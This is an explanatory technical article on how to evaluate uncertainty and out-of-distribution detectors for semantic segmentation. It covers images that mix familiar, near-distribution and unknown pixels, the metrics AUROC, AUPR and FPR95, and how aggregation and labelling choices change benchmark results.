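# In-distribution, near-distribution and out-of-distribution pixels in one image, and how to evaluate uncertainty detectors on them

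## Background: pixel classes, distribution shift and uncertainty scores

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list, such as road, car or sky. Neural networks do this well on images that resemble their training images and often badly on others. Researchers therefore add a second output, an uncertainty score for each pixel, which is higher where the predicted class is less reliable. An automated vehicle can then stop smoothly or hand control to a person when pixels in its path have high scores. These scores are hard to test partly because a single photograph from an unfamiliar place usually contains pixels that match the training data, pixels that almost match it, and pixels of things outside the list of classes.

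*Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) opens with a photograph of this kind from the SAX driving dataset, showing a horse on the road. The rest of the scene is mostly ordinary, and the segmentation network labels the great majority of the pixels correctly. Some of the greenery differs from that in the training images, and the network labels it inconsistently, sometimes as vegetation and sometimes as terrain. The horse belongs to none of the network's classes, so any label the network gives it is wrong.

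### A fixed list of classes

That network's labelled training images come from Cityscapes, a set of 5,000 street photographs from fifty cities, nearly all in Germany. Annotators sorted the pixels into 19 classes. Six are vehicles (bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train), two are for people (person and rider), and the other eleven are road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation, sky, building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign and traffic light. They labelled pixels "void" if they were ambiguous or fit none of these classes. Labelling and checking took about an hour and a half per image, according to Williams (2024), in *Learning Distributional Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of the same work at Oxford. This makes it impractical to label images of every kind of place a car might reach.

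For each pixel, a segmentation network with K classes computes K unbounded numbers called logits, l₁ to l_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

and the predicted class is the one with the largest pₖ. Nothing in this procedure corresponds to "none of the above". The probabilities add up to one over the 19 known classes whatever is in front of the camera, and taking the largest always returns one of them. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. A pixel with logits (2, 1, 0) for three classes and a pixel with logits (12, 11, 10) both come out at about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), although the logits of the first are far lower for every class.

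For a robot, assigning a wrong known class can be worse than giving no answer. If the network labels the horse as something static, the vehicle may drive on. If it labels the horse as some other moving thing, the software that predicts and tracks movement will use the wrong class. A designer can add a (K+1)th output for everything else and train it on the void pixels, which makes a right answer for the horse possible. But void pixels are a small part of Cityscapes and come from the same German city streets as the rest of the dataset. They cover little of what might appear in the New Forest, the rural district of southern England where horses roam freely and the Oxford group collected some of its images.

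### Three kinds of pixel, two sources of error

An in-distribution pixel belongs to a known class and resembles the labelled training examples of that class, as do most pixels of cars and signs in a SAX image. An out-of-distribution (OoD) pixel is clearly unlike the training data and typically belongs to a class the network does not have, such as the horse in the horse photograph. A near-distribution pixel differs from the training data but stays close to it in meaning or appearance, so its predicted class may be right or wrong. The unfamiliar greenery in the same photograph is an example. A mixed image contains at least two of these three kinds of pixel. Williams and colleagues report that all three occur together within SAX images, and they call this combination a significant challenge for uncertainty estimation and OoD detection.

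The boundaries between these kinds of pixel are not sharp, and researchers have not agreed on terms for them. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) notes that OoD has no universally accepted definition and reserves the term for objects from semantic categories absent from training. It uses "anomaly" for a rare instance within the known distribution, such as an odd type of vehicle, which a model may or may not classify correctly. This is close to the idea of a near-distribution pixel. But the survey also uses "anomalies" for the foreign objects pasted into one benchmark's images, so readers cannot tell from the word alone which kind of pixel it refers to.

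Distributional uncertainty is the uncertainty behind errors caused by a difference between training and test data. Williams and colleagues split it into two components, one from unknown classes and the other from known classes with an unfamiliar appearance. Pixels of either kind can be near to or far from the training data. Heather moorland in the Scottish Highlands is an example of a known class far from the training data. It counts as terrain under the Cityscapes labelling policy, which the Oxford annotators followed, but it has little in common with the patches of grass that carry that label in a German city. A bus stop is an unknown class close to the training data, because it has no class in Cityscapes but its posts and panels look much like the poles and signs that do. Williams and colleagues count every prediction on an undefined class as an error, however sensible the nearest known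 class might be.

Even the cause depends on how broadly a class is defined. The 2024 paper lists gravel roads among things that Cityscapes does not define, while Williams's thesis describes them as a common form of the class road in the Highlands.

Most of the literature instead divides uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty could be removed by better data or a better model. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the observation, for example because of fog, darkness, rain on the lens or a distant object only a few pixels wide. These conditions matter for mixed images because they cause errors on pixels of familiar things. Williams argues that distributional uncertainty can be of either kind, depending on the designer's choices. It seems epistemic because more varied labelled images would reduce it. But if the network has 19 outputs and none is for horses, no amount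 of training data lets it label the horse correctly, so the error is irreducible. If the designer adds a twentieth output for everything else, more examples of everything else would help. Williams uses this argument to suggest that, if distributional uncertainty can count as a property of the input, a network can learn to estimate it from the image in a single pass, without sampling many versions of the network.

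"Distributional uncertainty" has a second technical meaning. In *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2025) use evidential deep learning, which divides predictive uncertainty into data, distributional and model parts. The distributional part is the spread of a probability distribution over the class probabilities, and they estimate it at each pixel as the variance of a Beta distribution over inlier and outlier. Their distributional uncertainty is therefore a number that a network computes, whereas Williams uses the term for a category of causes of error, which any given score may or may not track.

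### What the scores compute

The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the maximum softmax probability:

u = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

It needs one pass through the network and no additional training, but networks are often confident about unfamiliar inputs. Williams reviews several proposed reasons. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others widens, which pushes logits towards extreme values. Networks built from rectified linear units also divide feature space into regions that extend without limit, so a pixel whose features lie far from every training example can still receive an enormous logit for one class. Rescaling the probabilities does not fix this, because a detector depends on how confidence ranks pixels, and in the studies he cites, both the ranking and the average confidence are wrong under distribution shift.

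Predictive entropy uses all K probabilities:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class holds all the probability and reaches its maximum of log K (about 2.94 for 19 classes, using natural logarithms) when all K classes are equally likely. It can distinguish pixels that have the same maximum probability. If the top class has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 when one other class holds the rest and 2.14 when the rest is spread evenly over the other 18 classes.

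Mutual information requires several predictions for the same pixel. One way to get them is an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights and train separately on the same data. Another is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly and switches off a random subset of its units each time. Given M predictions p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᴹ⁾ with average p̄,

MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾)

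This is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and it measures how much the predictions disagree. The example below is a pixel of greenery for which vegetation and terrain are the only candidate classes. Two of the cases are from Williams's thesis, which gives their entropy as 0.3 because it uses base-10 logarithms; the values below use natural logarithms.

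| Individual predictions (vegetation, terrain) | Average prediction | Predictive entropy | Average individual entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| All (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When every prediction assigns equal probability to vegetation and terrain, entropy is at its maximum for two classes, and mutual information is zero because the predictions are identical. When half of the predictions assign probability 1 to vegetation and half assign probability 1 to terrain, entropy is the same, but mutual information is now equal to it. When every prediction assigns probability 1 to vegetation, entropy, mutual information and one minus the maximum softmax probability are all zero, even if the pixel actually shows terrain or a horse.

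Whether to flag a pixel whose prediction is evenly split between classes depends on what the detector is for. Shoeb and colleagues rearrange the formula to express predictive entropy as mutual information plus the expected entropy of the individual predictions, and they conclude that entropy reliably indicates an OoD pixel only where no ambiguous familiar pixels exist. Street scenes contain many such ambiguous pixels, for example on signs too distant to read or along the edge where leaves meet sky. High entropy there is a false alarm for someone searching for unknown objects, but it is worth flagging, whatever its cause, for someone who wants to know where the segmentation is likely to be wrong. Mutual information also takes more compute, since every extra prediction requires another pass through a network. Williams and colleagues used eight dropout samples, and ensembles of five and ten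 networks.

Feature distance works one step earlier, on the vector of features z that the network computes for a pixel before it computes the logits. The detector keeps a summary of the training features, typically a mean for each class, and measures how far the new pixel lies from the nearest one. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(z) = minₖ √[(z − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μₖ)]

where μₖ is the mean feature of class k and S is the covariance of the training features. A departure then counts for more along directions in which the training features vary little. The method that Williams and colleagues propose instead scales the feature vectors and the class averages, which they call prototypes, to unit length and takes the cosine similarity between them. A pixel counts as certain if its similarity to the closest prototype exceeds a threshold γ.

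In an example with invented numbers, a horse pixel has similarities of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05 to three prototypes, and the threshold γ is 0.6. The detector marks the pixel uncertain because its highest similarity is below γ. Softmax, with the temperature of 0.07 that Williams and colleagues use, still gives the closest class a probability of 0.98. This is because softmax depends on how much closer the pixel is to one class than to the others, not on whether it is close to any of them.

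Distance between features is useful only if the features capture the relevant differences, and features from a network trained on 19 classes may not capture those between a horse and a hedge. Williams describes an experiment on whole images, with ImageNet as the training distribution, in which the better family of scores depended on the kind of unfamiliar image. Scores from logits and softmax were better at detecting unfamiliar plant species, which differ from the known ones in fine detail, while feature-based scores were better at detecting pictures of textures, which differ broadly from ImageNet's objects. If the same holds for pixels, the best score for near-distribution pixels may not be the best one for pixels far from the training data.

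### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

A score becomes a decision once somebody picks a threshold δ and flags every pixel with u > δ. To compare detectors without settling on one threshold, benchmarks declare some pixels positive and the others negative, then count what happens as δ moves. In OoD detection the OoD pixels are the positives. A flagged positive is a true positive (TP) and an unflagged one a false negative (FN); a flagged negative is a false positive (FP) and an unflagged one a true negative (TN). Three ratios follow:

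recall, or true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half:

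AUROC = P(u⁺ > u⁻) + ½ P(u⁺ = u⁻)

A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. AUPR, also written AUPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall, ∫ precision d(recall). In practice it is close to average precision, the mean of the precision values at each positive in the ranking. FPR95 is the smallest false positive rate (the share of negatives that the detector flags) over all thresholds δ for which recall is at least 0.95.

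A six-pixel example shows how to compute AUROC, average precision and FPR95. Suppose two horse pixels score 0.9 and 0.4, and four familiar pixels score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are eight possible pairs of a horse pixel and a familiar pixel, and the horse pixel scores higher in seven of them, so AUROC is 0.875. Precision is 1 at the first horse pixel in the ranking and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83. Catching both horse pixels requires a threshold just under 0.4, which also flags one of the four familiar pixels, so FPR95 is 0.25. Replacing each familiar pixel with a hundred identical ones leaves AUROC and FPR95 unchanged but lowers average precision to 0.51, because a hundred familiar pixels now rank above the second horse pixel.

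Shoeb and colleagues prefer AUPR to AUROC for OoD segmentation because AUPR is sensitive to the share of positives, and OoD pixels are usually rare. A detector can have an excellent AUROC while most of the pixels it flags are ordinary road. This sensitivity also means that AUPR values from test sets with different shares of positives are not directly comparable. Williams and colleagues describe both the receiver operating characteristic curve and the precision-recall curve as insensitive to the share of positives, but this is false of the precision-recall curve.

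### Which pixel is the positive one

Williams and colleagues score their detectors on misclassification detection, the task of deciding whether a pixel's predicted class is wrong, rather than on OoD detection. They define the accurate pixel as the positive and "certain" as the positive verdict, so their false positive is a pixel that the network misclassified and marked certain, such as part of a horse labelled as terrain. In OoD detection, that pixel would be a false negative, and a false positive would be a pixel of familiar road flagged as OoD. A low false positive rate therefore means few undetected errors in their results, but few false alarms in most OoD benchmarks.

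The choice changes the metric values as well as the terminology, even when the detector is the same. Suppose the network labels the four familiar pixels in the example correctly and the two horse pixels wrongly, and reverse the score so that it ranks pixels by certainty. AUROC is still 0.875 because the same seven pairs are in order, but average precision rises from 0.83 to 0.95 and FPR95 rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

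Published figures can differ much more than that. Williams and colleagues report an AUPR of 0.71 for maximum softmax probability on the London images of SAX. Shoeb and colleagues list an AUPR of 0.16 for the same score on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark of unexpected objects on roads. The images and networks differ, but even without those differences the gap would not be evidence that the score works better in London, because the two evaluations define positives differently. In the SAX evaluation, the positives are the pixels that the network labels correctly, which are more than half of the pixels in the London images for a network trained only on Cityscapes. In the SegmentMeIfYouCan evaluation, they are the pixels of an obstacle on the road, a small fraction of the total.

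The two tasks also differ on some of the pixels a detector should flag, especially near-distribution ones. Suppose again that an image contains unfamiliar greenery, which the annotators labelled vegetation. The network predicts terrain, and the detector flags the pixels. This is a success in misclassification detection, but a false alarm in an OoD benchmark that treats every pixel of a known class as a negative.

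## What one label and one score per image leave out

Researchers first developed many OoD detectors for image classifiers, which assign one class to a whole photograph. Benchmarks for these detectors label each test image either in-distribution or OoD, and the detector gives each image one score. In a street scene that combines familiar road, unfamiliar greenery and a horse, either label is wrong for some of the pixels, and the image's score can be low even when the detector gives the horse a high score.

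### The image-level protocol

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, set out a standard form of the test and ran nearly 40 detection methods through it. They define the problem over pairs of an image and a single label, and an image is OoD if its label is not among the classifier's classes. Their largest benchmark takes its known classes from ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. It works like this:

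1. Take a classifier that somebody has trained on the ImageNet training photographs.
2. Use 45,000 other ImageNet photographs as the in-distribution test set, and keep a further 5,000 for tuning.
3. Choose several datasets whose categories should not overlap with the 1,000 known ones, and use each as a separate OoD test set.
4. Compute one score for every test image, such as one minus the maximum softmax probability.
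5. For each OoD set, compute one AUROC, with its images as positives and the ImageNet test images as negatives, then average over the sets in a group.

The terms "near-OoD" and "far-OoD" apply to whole datasets. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OoD sets by content. The near-OoD sets also show distinct objects, while the far-OoD sets show digits, textures or scenery. ImageNet's classes are too varied for this, so they sorted its OoD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them, and "near" there means difficult. For ImageNet, maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0.76 on the near-OoD group and 0.85 on the far-OoD group, partly because they grouped the sets by difficulty. Closeness in content doesn't always make detection harder, either. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, maximum softmax probability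 has an AUROC of 0.80 on the near-OoD group and 0.78 on the far-OoD group.

A near-OoD image is supposed to contain no known class, so it is not the image-level equivalent of a near-distribution pixel, which may well belong to a known class.

The standard test omits shifted images of known classes, but "full-spectrum" tests include them as in-distribution. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 photographs with artificial corruptions of varying severity, a set of images showing known objects in unusual visual styles, and a set of newly sampled photographs. The near-OoD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10%, with maximum softmax probability dropping from 0.76 to 0.61. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to flag shifted images of known classes as OoD, which they consider a fault because a person would still call a blurred dog a dog.

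But the classifier's accuracy on known-class images is 76% in the standard test and only 54% in the full-spectrum test, so it misclassifies many of the shifted images. Flagging those misclassified images would count as a success in misclassification detection, as it would for the greenery mislabelled as terrain. Full-spectrum tests still keep familiar, shifted and unknown content in separate images.

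### Known objects in OoD images

An ImageNet photograph labelled "hummingbird" may show a small bird in front of a large area of leaves. For a segmentation network with the Cityscapes classes, the bird is unknown but the leaves belong to the vegetation class, so labelling the whole photograph OoD would be wrong for most of its pixels. This mislabelling also affects training, because some methods, including one in Williams's thesis, use a large collection of general photographs as OoD examples.

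Even for image classifiers, OoD test sets contain many known objects. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of twelve test sets that researchers had used as OoD data for ImageNet. They counted an image as OoD only if no object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes was visible, even in the background, and left out unclear cases. In ten of the twelve sets, at least 20% of the images contained a known object. The share was 59.5% in Places, a set of scene photographs, and 57.0% in Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi. It was lowest in a set of plant photographs from the iNaturalist project (2.5%) and in OpenImage-O (4.9%), where human labellers had selected the images.

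Some of this contamination is visible in the category names. Places has a category "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet has a class "hay". Bitterwolf and colleagues call this categorical contamination, and researchers can remove it by comparing the two lists of categories. Incidental contamination occurs in individual images, such as a photograph of the sky that contains a plane, a table knife beside a plate, or a picture labelled "striped" in which the stripes belong to a zebra. These are mixed images, but their labels don't indicate that. In Textures, a set of photographs of surface patterns, 25.6% of the images contained known objects. Other researchers had already dropped four overlapping categories, such as "honeycombed", but 20.0% of the remaining images still contained known objects.

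Contamination also penalises good detectors. One test photograph shows a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested two classifiers on it. The stronger one, a Vision Transformer, recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the detector accepted the image as in-distribution, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50, an older and weaker network, missed the oranges and misidentified the bat as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection.

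Bitterwolf and colleagues then removed the contaminated images and measured each detector's false positive rate, the share of OoD images it wrongly accepted. (They treat in-distribution images as positives; OpenOOD does the reverse.) On Species, the rate fell by 25.6% for maximum softmax probability and by 33.2% for Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two scores. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the apparent errors were images that contained a known object.

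One of the contaminated sets is half of OpenOOD's near-OoD group for ImageNet. This is SSB-hard, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 41.6% of the images. Suppose a detector ranks every truly unknown image above every ImageNet image, but scores images with a known object just as it scores ImageNet's own. Its AUROC on such a set would be

0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5 = 0.79

even though it makes no mistake about whether a known object is present. OpenOOD uses 980 of SSB-hard's 1,000 categories, so the exact share of contaminated images there may differ.

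The other half of the near-OoD group is NINCO, a replacement set that Bitterwolf and colleagues built by inspecting every image. It has 5,879 images in 64 categories, and they removed any image in which a known object was even partly visible. This makes the OoD label correct but excludes mixed images, which are the normal case on a road. An ImageNet test photograph, by contrast, counts as in-distribution because of one labelled object, whatever else is in it.

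The usual OoD benchmark for object detectors also labels whole images, although a detector draws a box around each object, assigns it a class and scores it separately. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examines this benchmark. Its known classes come from Pascal VOC, which has 20 everyday object classes, or from BDD100K, a driving dataset. Its OoD images come from two other collections. The benchmark's designers assumed that none of these images contains a known class, so the benchmark counts every box in an OoD image as an error and every box in an in-distribution image as correct. Montoya and colleagues found people in the OoD images, some without annotations. They also found dining tables, a known class in Pascal VOC, in images where the annotators had labelled only the cutlery, glasses and food. If a detector correctly found a person in one of these images, the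 benchmark would count the box as an error, and it would count a second error if the uncertainty score rated the box as reliable.

An evaluation that scores only the detector's boxes leaves out any unknown object that the detector doesn't box. When Montoya and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, with the BDD100K classes, it drew no boxes in 59% of the images from one of the OoD sets. The AUROC for that set therefore covers only about 40% of its images. In one example, the detector ignores a group of camels and draws a mistaken "car" box elsewhere in the image. An uncertainty score that flags the "car" box does well on AUROC and FPR95, even though the detector missed the camels.

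Montoya and colleagues' replacement benchmark adds measures based on the annotated unknown objects, including the shares that the detector finds and that it assigns to a known class. It also has separate test sets for unknown objects close to the known classes, such as foxes and zebras when dogs and horses are known, and for more distant ones. Detectors missed the distant objects more often, but more often mistook the close ones for known classes. A single AUROC would combine these two kinds of failure. However, they also cleaned the data by removing every OoD image that contained a known object, so they had to leave out an existing measure of how unknown objects affect performance on known ones, which requires images containing both.

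### From pixel scores to an image score

A segmentation network gives every pixel its own score, or about two million scores for a Cityscapes-sized image. An image-level benchmark requires one score per image, so researchers must combine the pixel scores, a step called aggregation. They usually take the mean of all the scores. They can also take the maximum, the mean over a fixed fraction of pixels with the highest scores, the mean of all scores above a threshold, or the mean within the highest-scoring small patch.

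The choice of how to combine pixel scores into one image score can reverse the ranking of two images. For example, four images of 2048 by 1024 pixels might each have a score of 0.05 at most pixels. In the first, a distant horse covers 64 by 64 pixels, each scoring 0.9. The second has no unknown object, but a continuous area of unfamiliar greenery covers 10% of the image and scores 0.3. The third contains both the horse and the greenery. The fourth is entirely familiar apart from one stray pixel that scores 0.95.

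| Image | Mean | Maximum | Mean of top 1% | Mean of top 0.5% | Mean of scores above 0.2 | Highest 10 × 10 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.052 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Greenery | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Horse and greenery | 0.077 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One stray pixel | 0.050 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

The greenery image has a higher mean score than the horse image. The horse covers only 0.2% of the pixels, so it raises the mean by less than 0.002, while the greenery raises it by 0.025. A benchmark that labels the horse image OoD and the greenery image in-distribution would count this as a ranking error, even though the detector scored every horse pixel three times as high as any greenery pixel.

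Taking the maximum pixel score ranks the horse image above the greenery image, but it ranks the image with the stray pixel above both. Averaging the highest-scoring fraction of pixels removes the stray pixel's influence but makes the ranking depend on the object's size. The top 1% of the horse image is about 21,000 pixels, and the horse supplies only 4,096 of them, so the greenery image still ranks higher. The horse image ranks above it only when the fraction is below about 0.66%. A designer who does not know how large the unknown objects will be cannot choose the right fraction in advance.

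*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) analyses these weaknesses formally. The mean cannot distinguish a small region of high uncertainty from slight uncertainty everywhere. A top-fraction score changes when the image is cropped. For instance, cropping out half of the familiar background from the horse image raises its top-1% score from 0.22 to 0.38, although the horse's pixels have not changed. The mean above a threshold can fall when uncertainty rises. In the table, adding unfamiliar greenery to the horse image lowers this score from 0.90 to 0.31, because more than 200,000 moderately uncertain pixels enter the average. The image with both the horse and the greenery scores almost the same as the image with only the greenery.

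The highest patch does best on these four invented images, but it can fail badly on real ones. In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) trained segmentation networks on images from the video game GTA V and used Cityscapes photographs as the OoD set. They gave each image one score, either the sum over all pixels (which ranks images of equal size exactly as the mean does) or the sum within the highest-scoring patch of 10 by 10 pixels. The AUROC for separating photographs from game images was as follows.

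| Pixel score | Highest patch | Whole-image sum |
|---|---|---|
| One minus maximum softmax probability, single network | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Predictive entropy, ensemble of five | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Mutual information, ensemble of five | 0.91 | 0.90 |

When Kahl and colleagues scored each image by its highest-scoring patch, using softmax pixel scores, the familiar game image scored higher than the unfamiliar one in about two out of three pairs. Summing the same pixel scores over the whole image gave a respectable detector. For the ensemble's mutual information, the choice of aggregation made almost no difference.

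How Kahl and colleagues prepared the data probably explains part of this. They randomly switched the labels of five common classes, including road and car, a third of the time to create ambiguity. A network trained on such labels should be unsure about large areas of familiar images, so a game image can easily contain a patch with very high entropy. But the members of an ensemble can all learn the same ambiguity, and mutual information is low where they agree. Guarino and colleagues, who used the same two datasets, also describe the uncertainty as high but concentrated in the game images, for example on the front of the camera car, and more diffuse in Cityscapes.

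On medical images the ranking of aggregation methods can reverse. For lung nodules in CT scans, with malignant nodules as the OoD set, aggregating the softmax score by the highest patch score gave an AUROC of 0.86, while the mean above a threshold gave 0.59. Kahl and colleagues did not use the whole-image sum there because it grew with the size of the nodule. Larger nodules have longer boundaries, where uncertainty tends to concentrate. They recommend trying several aggregation methods on each dataset, which does not require retraining the network.

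Cityscapes and the game images have the same 19 classes, and every Cityscapes photograph has the OoD label. The AUROC of 0.91 therefore measures how well the image score separates the two datasets. It is mostly evidence about appearance shift across the whole frame, where adding up all the pixels should work best. These experiments do not test whether an image score can reveal an unknown object in a street.

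In a follow-up covering ten datasets, including street scenes, crops, microscopy and medical scans, Guarino and colleagues confirm that the mean is a poor default and find no single method that is best everywhere. They add scores for the spatial pattern of the uncertainty, such as the share that lies along edges or in clusters, which improved detection of both OoD images and failed segmentations. They also combine several image scores into one by fitting a probability distribution, a mixture of Gaussians, to the scores of known in-distribution images. A new image's final score is its negative log-likelihood under that distribution. This combination performed well across the datasets, and they suggest it as the default when a user does not know what the uncertainty in OoD images will look like. Unlike a pixel score, the combined score is high for any unusual combination of image scores, so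 even an image with unusually little uncertainty could rank as OoD.

### Decisions about a whole image

One score per image is the right output when a decision applies to the whole image, as in medical review. Kahl and colleagues question whether it makes sense to hand individual pixels to a human expert, and Guarino and colleagues point out that a specialist who receives part of a scan has to review the image anyway. The score should therefore help decide whether the segmentation as a whole is good enough to keep.

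The choice of image score can make a large difference. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) compares methods by the average Dice score of the segmentations that remain after a user rejects the least certain ones. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and annotated regions on a scale from 0 to 1. On kidney tumour and Covid scans, the best method beat the mean entropy of a single network by more than 0.1 on average over all rejection thresholds. That method compares the segmentations from an ensemble's members and rejects images on which they overlap poorly, so it needs no pixel scores.

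An image score that is good at finding failed segmentations may not be the best at finding OoD images. Kahl and colleagues found that the ensemble's mutual information was much better than its entropy at separating Cityscapes from game images. But when they used the two scores, each summed over the image, to rank familiar game images by segmentation quality, entropy did better. The average error of the remaining images was 0.240 with entropy and 0.257 with mutual information. Images can be hard to segment because they are ambiguous, and mutual information is designed to exclude this ambiguity.

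Discarding a camera frame because the lens is covered or the sensor has failed is another whole-image decision. These faults affect nearly every pixel, so a mean over the frame loses little information. A designer should still test for them separately. Bitterwolf and colleagues made a set of simple synthetic images, partly to imitate camera failures, and found that surprisingly many detectors had trouble with them, including some that did well on natural photographs. Choosing which images to send to annotators is also a whole-image decision. For this task, the whole-image sum worked better than the highest patch score on the driving data, although Kahl and colleagues found it hard to improve much on random selection.

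A moving vehicle needs uncertainty scores for both the whole image and individual pixels. Williams describes a robot's operational design domain as the conditions in which its designers have shown that it operates safely, and he wants the robot to detect when it has left that domain. A change in the weather can affect the whole frame, and an image score may be enough to detect it. He also lists moving objects that the robot has never seen before. For these, the vehicle needs to locate the uncertain pixels, because a horse in a field beside the road and a horse in the vehicle's lane can produce the same image score.

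## How labelling rules decide what counts as a false alarm

Testing a detector's pixel scores requires a label for every pixel. The horse and the ordinary road are easy to label. The unfamiliar greenery is harder, because an annotator could reasonably label it familiar or unfamiliar, or exclude it as unclear. If a detector flags the greenery, that choice determines whether the flag counts as a false alarm, counts as a success, or is ignored.

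### Where the line falls

Williams draws the line formally when he describes the ideal data for training an OoD detector. He starts with a domain D, which describes the conditions in which a given camera records a set of known classes K, such as driving in London on dry, overcast summer days. Appearance matters here and location does not, so a car in Manchester fits the domain if it looks like the cars in London. X_D is the set of all images that contain instances from the domain. The two kinds of pixel are then:

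- in-distribution: pixels of images in X_D whose class is in K
- OoD: pixels of images in X_D whose class is not in K, plus every pixel of every other image

These definitions have no third set for near-distribution pixels. A familiar stretch of road is always in-distribution and a horse is always OoD, but a known class with an unfamiliar look can be either. For example, heather belongs to the class terrain. If a photograph shows heather beside a familiar-looking car, the car puts the photograph in X_D, so the heather is in-distribution. If a photograph shows the same heather and nothing familiar, every pixel in it is OoD. Williams probably did not intend this. Avoiding it would require a condition on each pixel's appearance, and somebody would have to decide how unusual terrain can look and still be in-distribution.

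He also uses "near-distribution" for training images that are different enough to cause errors but not so different that a network can detect them trivially. The boundary therefore depends on the network. Heather is near-distribution for a network that confuses it with vegetation, but not for one that has learned to label it correctly. A test set's annotations are fixed, so they cannot follow this boundary as the network improves.

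Whether a detection counts as a false alarm also depends on how the classes are defined. Williams shows a photograph from the New Forest in which a vehicle could drive on the unpaved ground beside a paved road. He asks whether "road" means a type of surface, any ground that a vehicle can cross, or whatever the local traffic rules allow. With the same image, network and detector's score, an OoD benchmark would count a flag on the unpaved ground as a false alarm if its annotators had labelled the ground "road", but as a success if they had labelled it "unpaved road", a new class.

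Some objects that a network has no class for still appear in its training images. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, point out that the void regions of Cityscapes are not strictly anomalies, because the network saw them during training. *Mask2Anomaly* (2023) describes a test that creates unknown classes by deleting the labels of some classes from the training set. The unknown objects in that test were seen in training without labels, whereas those in other tests were never seen at all. Unlabelled objects could be harder than unseen ones to detect using feature distance, since their features may lie close to those of other training pixels.

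### Would more training data help?

Williams argues that whether distributional uncertainty is reducible also depends on the list of classes, because it is irreducible for a network with K classes but reducible once the network has an extra "unknown" class. He then considers a network with a class for everything that exists, where better data or a better model could in principle remove every error.

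Williams rejects this design as impractical. One small network needs 400,000 parameters to reach 92.7% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, while a network with 90.1% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes needs 893 million. The images in the two datasets also differ in size and variety, so the number of classes does not explain the whole difference in parameters. He also cites CLIP, a large model of images and text, which took two weeks to train on 256 graphics processors, at a cost he puts in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

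His argument about a network with only K classes is correct for the predicted class but does not carry over to the uncertainty score. Such a network will always mislabel the horse, but more training data can help it learn to give the horse a high score. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, tested this with a network that kept its original classes. They fine-tuned it for four epochs on the 2,975 Cityscapes training images and, in each epoch, 297 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They used only COCO images without objects from the Cityscapes classes. Their loss was

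L = (1 − λ) · E_in[−log p_y] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ]

where y is the correct class of a Cityscapes pixel and λ is 0.9. The first term rewards correct labels on Cityscapes. The second is smallest when all K classes have equal probability, so it trains the network to have high entropy on the COCO images. A further step used a simple linear model to discard flagged regions that were probably false alarms. Together, the two steps made 52% fewer detection errors than the best baseline.

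Shoeb and colleagues repeated the entropy training on a newer network, without the second step. On the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the AUPR of entropy rose from 0.43 to 0.82 and FPR95 fell from 4.3% to 1.0%. Segmentation quality on the known classes fell by about two percentage points. The network still had no class for the obstacles, so every label it gave them was wrong and that error was irreducible. Its uncertainty about them was reducible, because the training made it far more informative.

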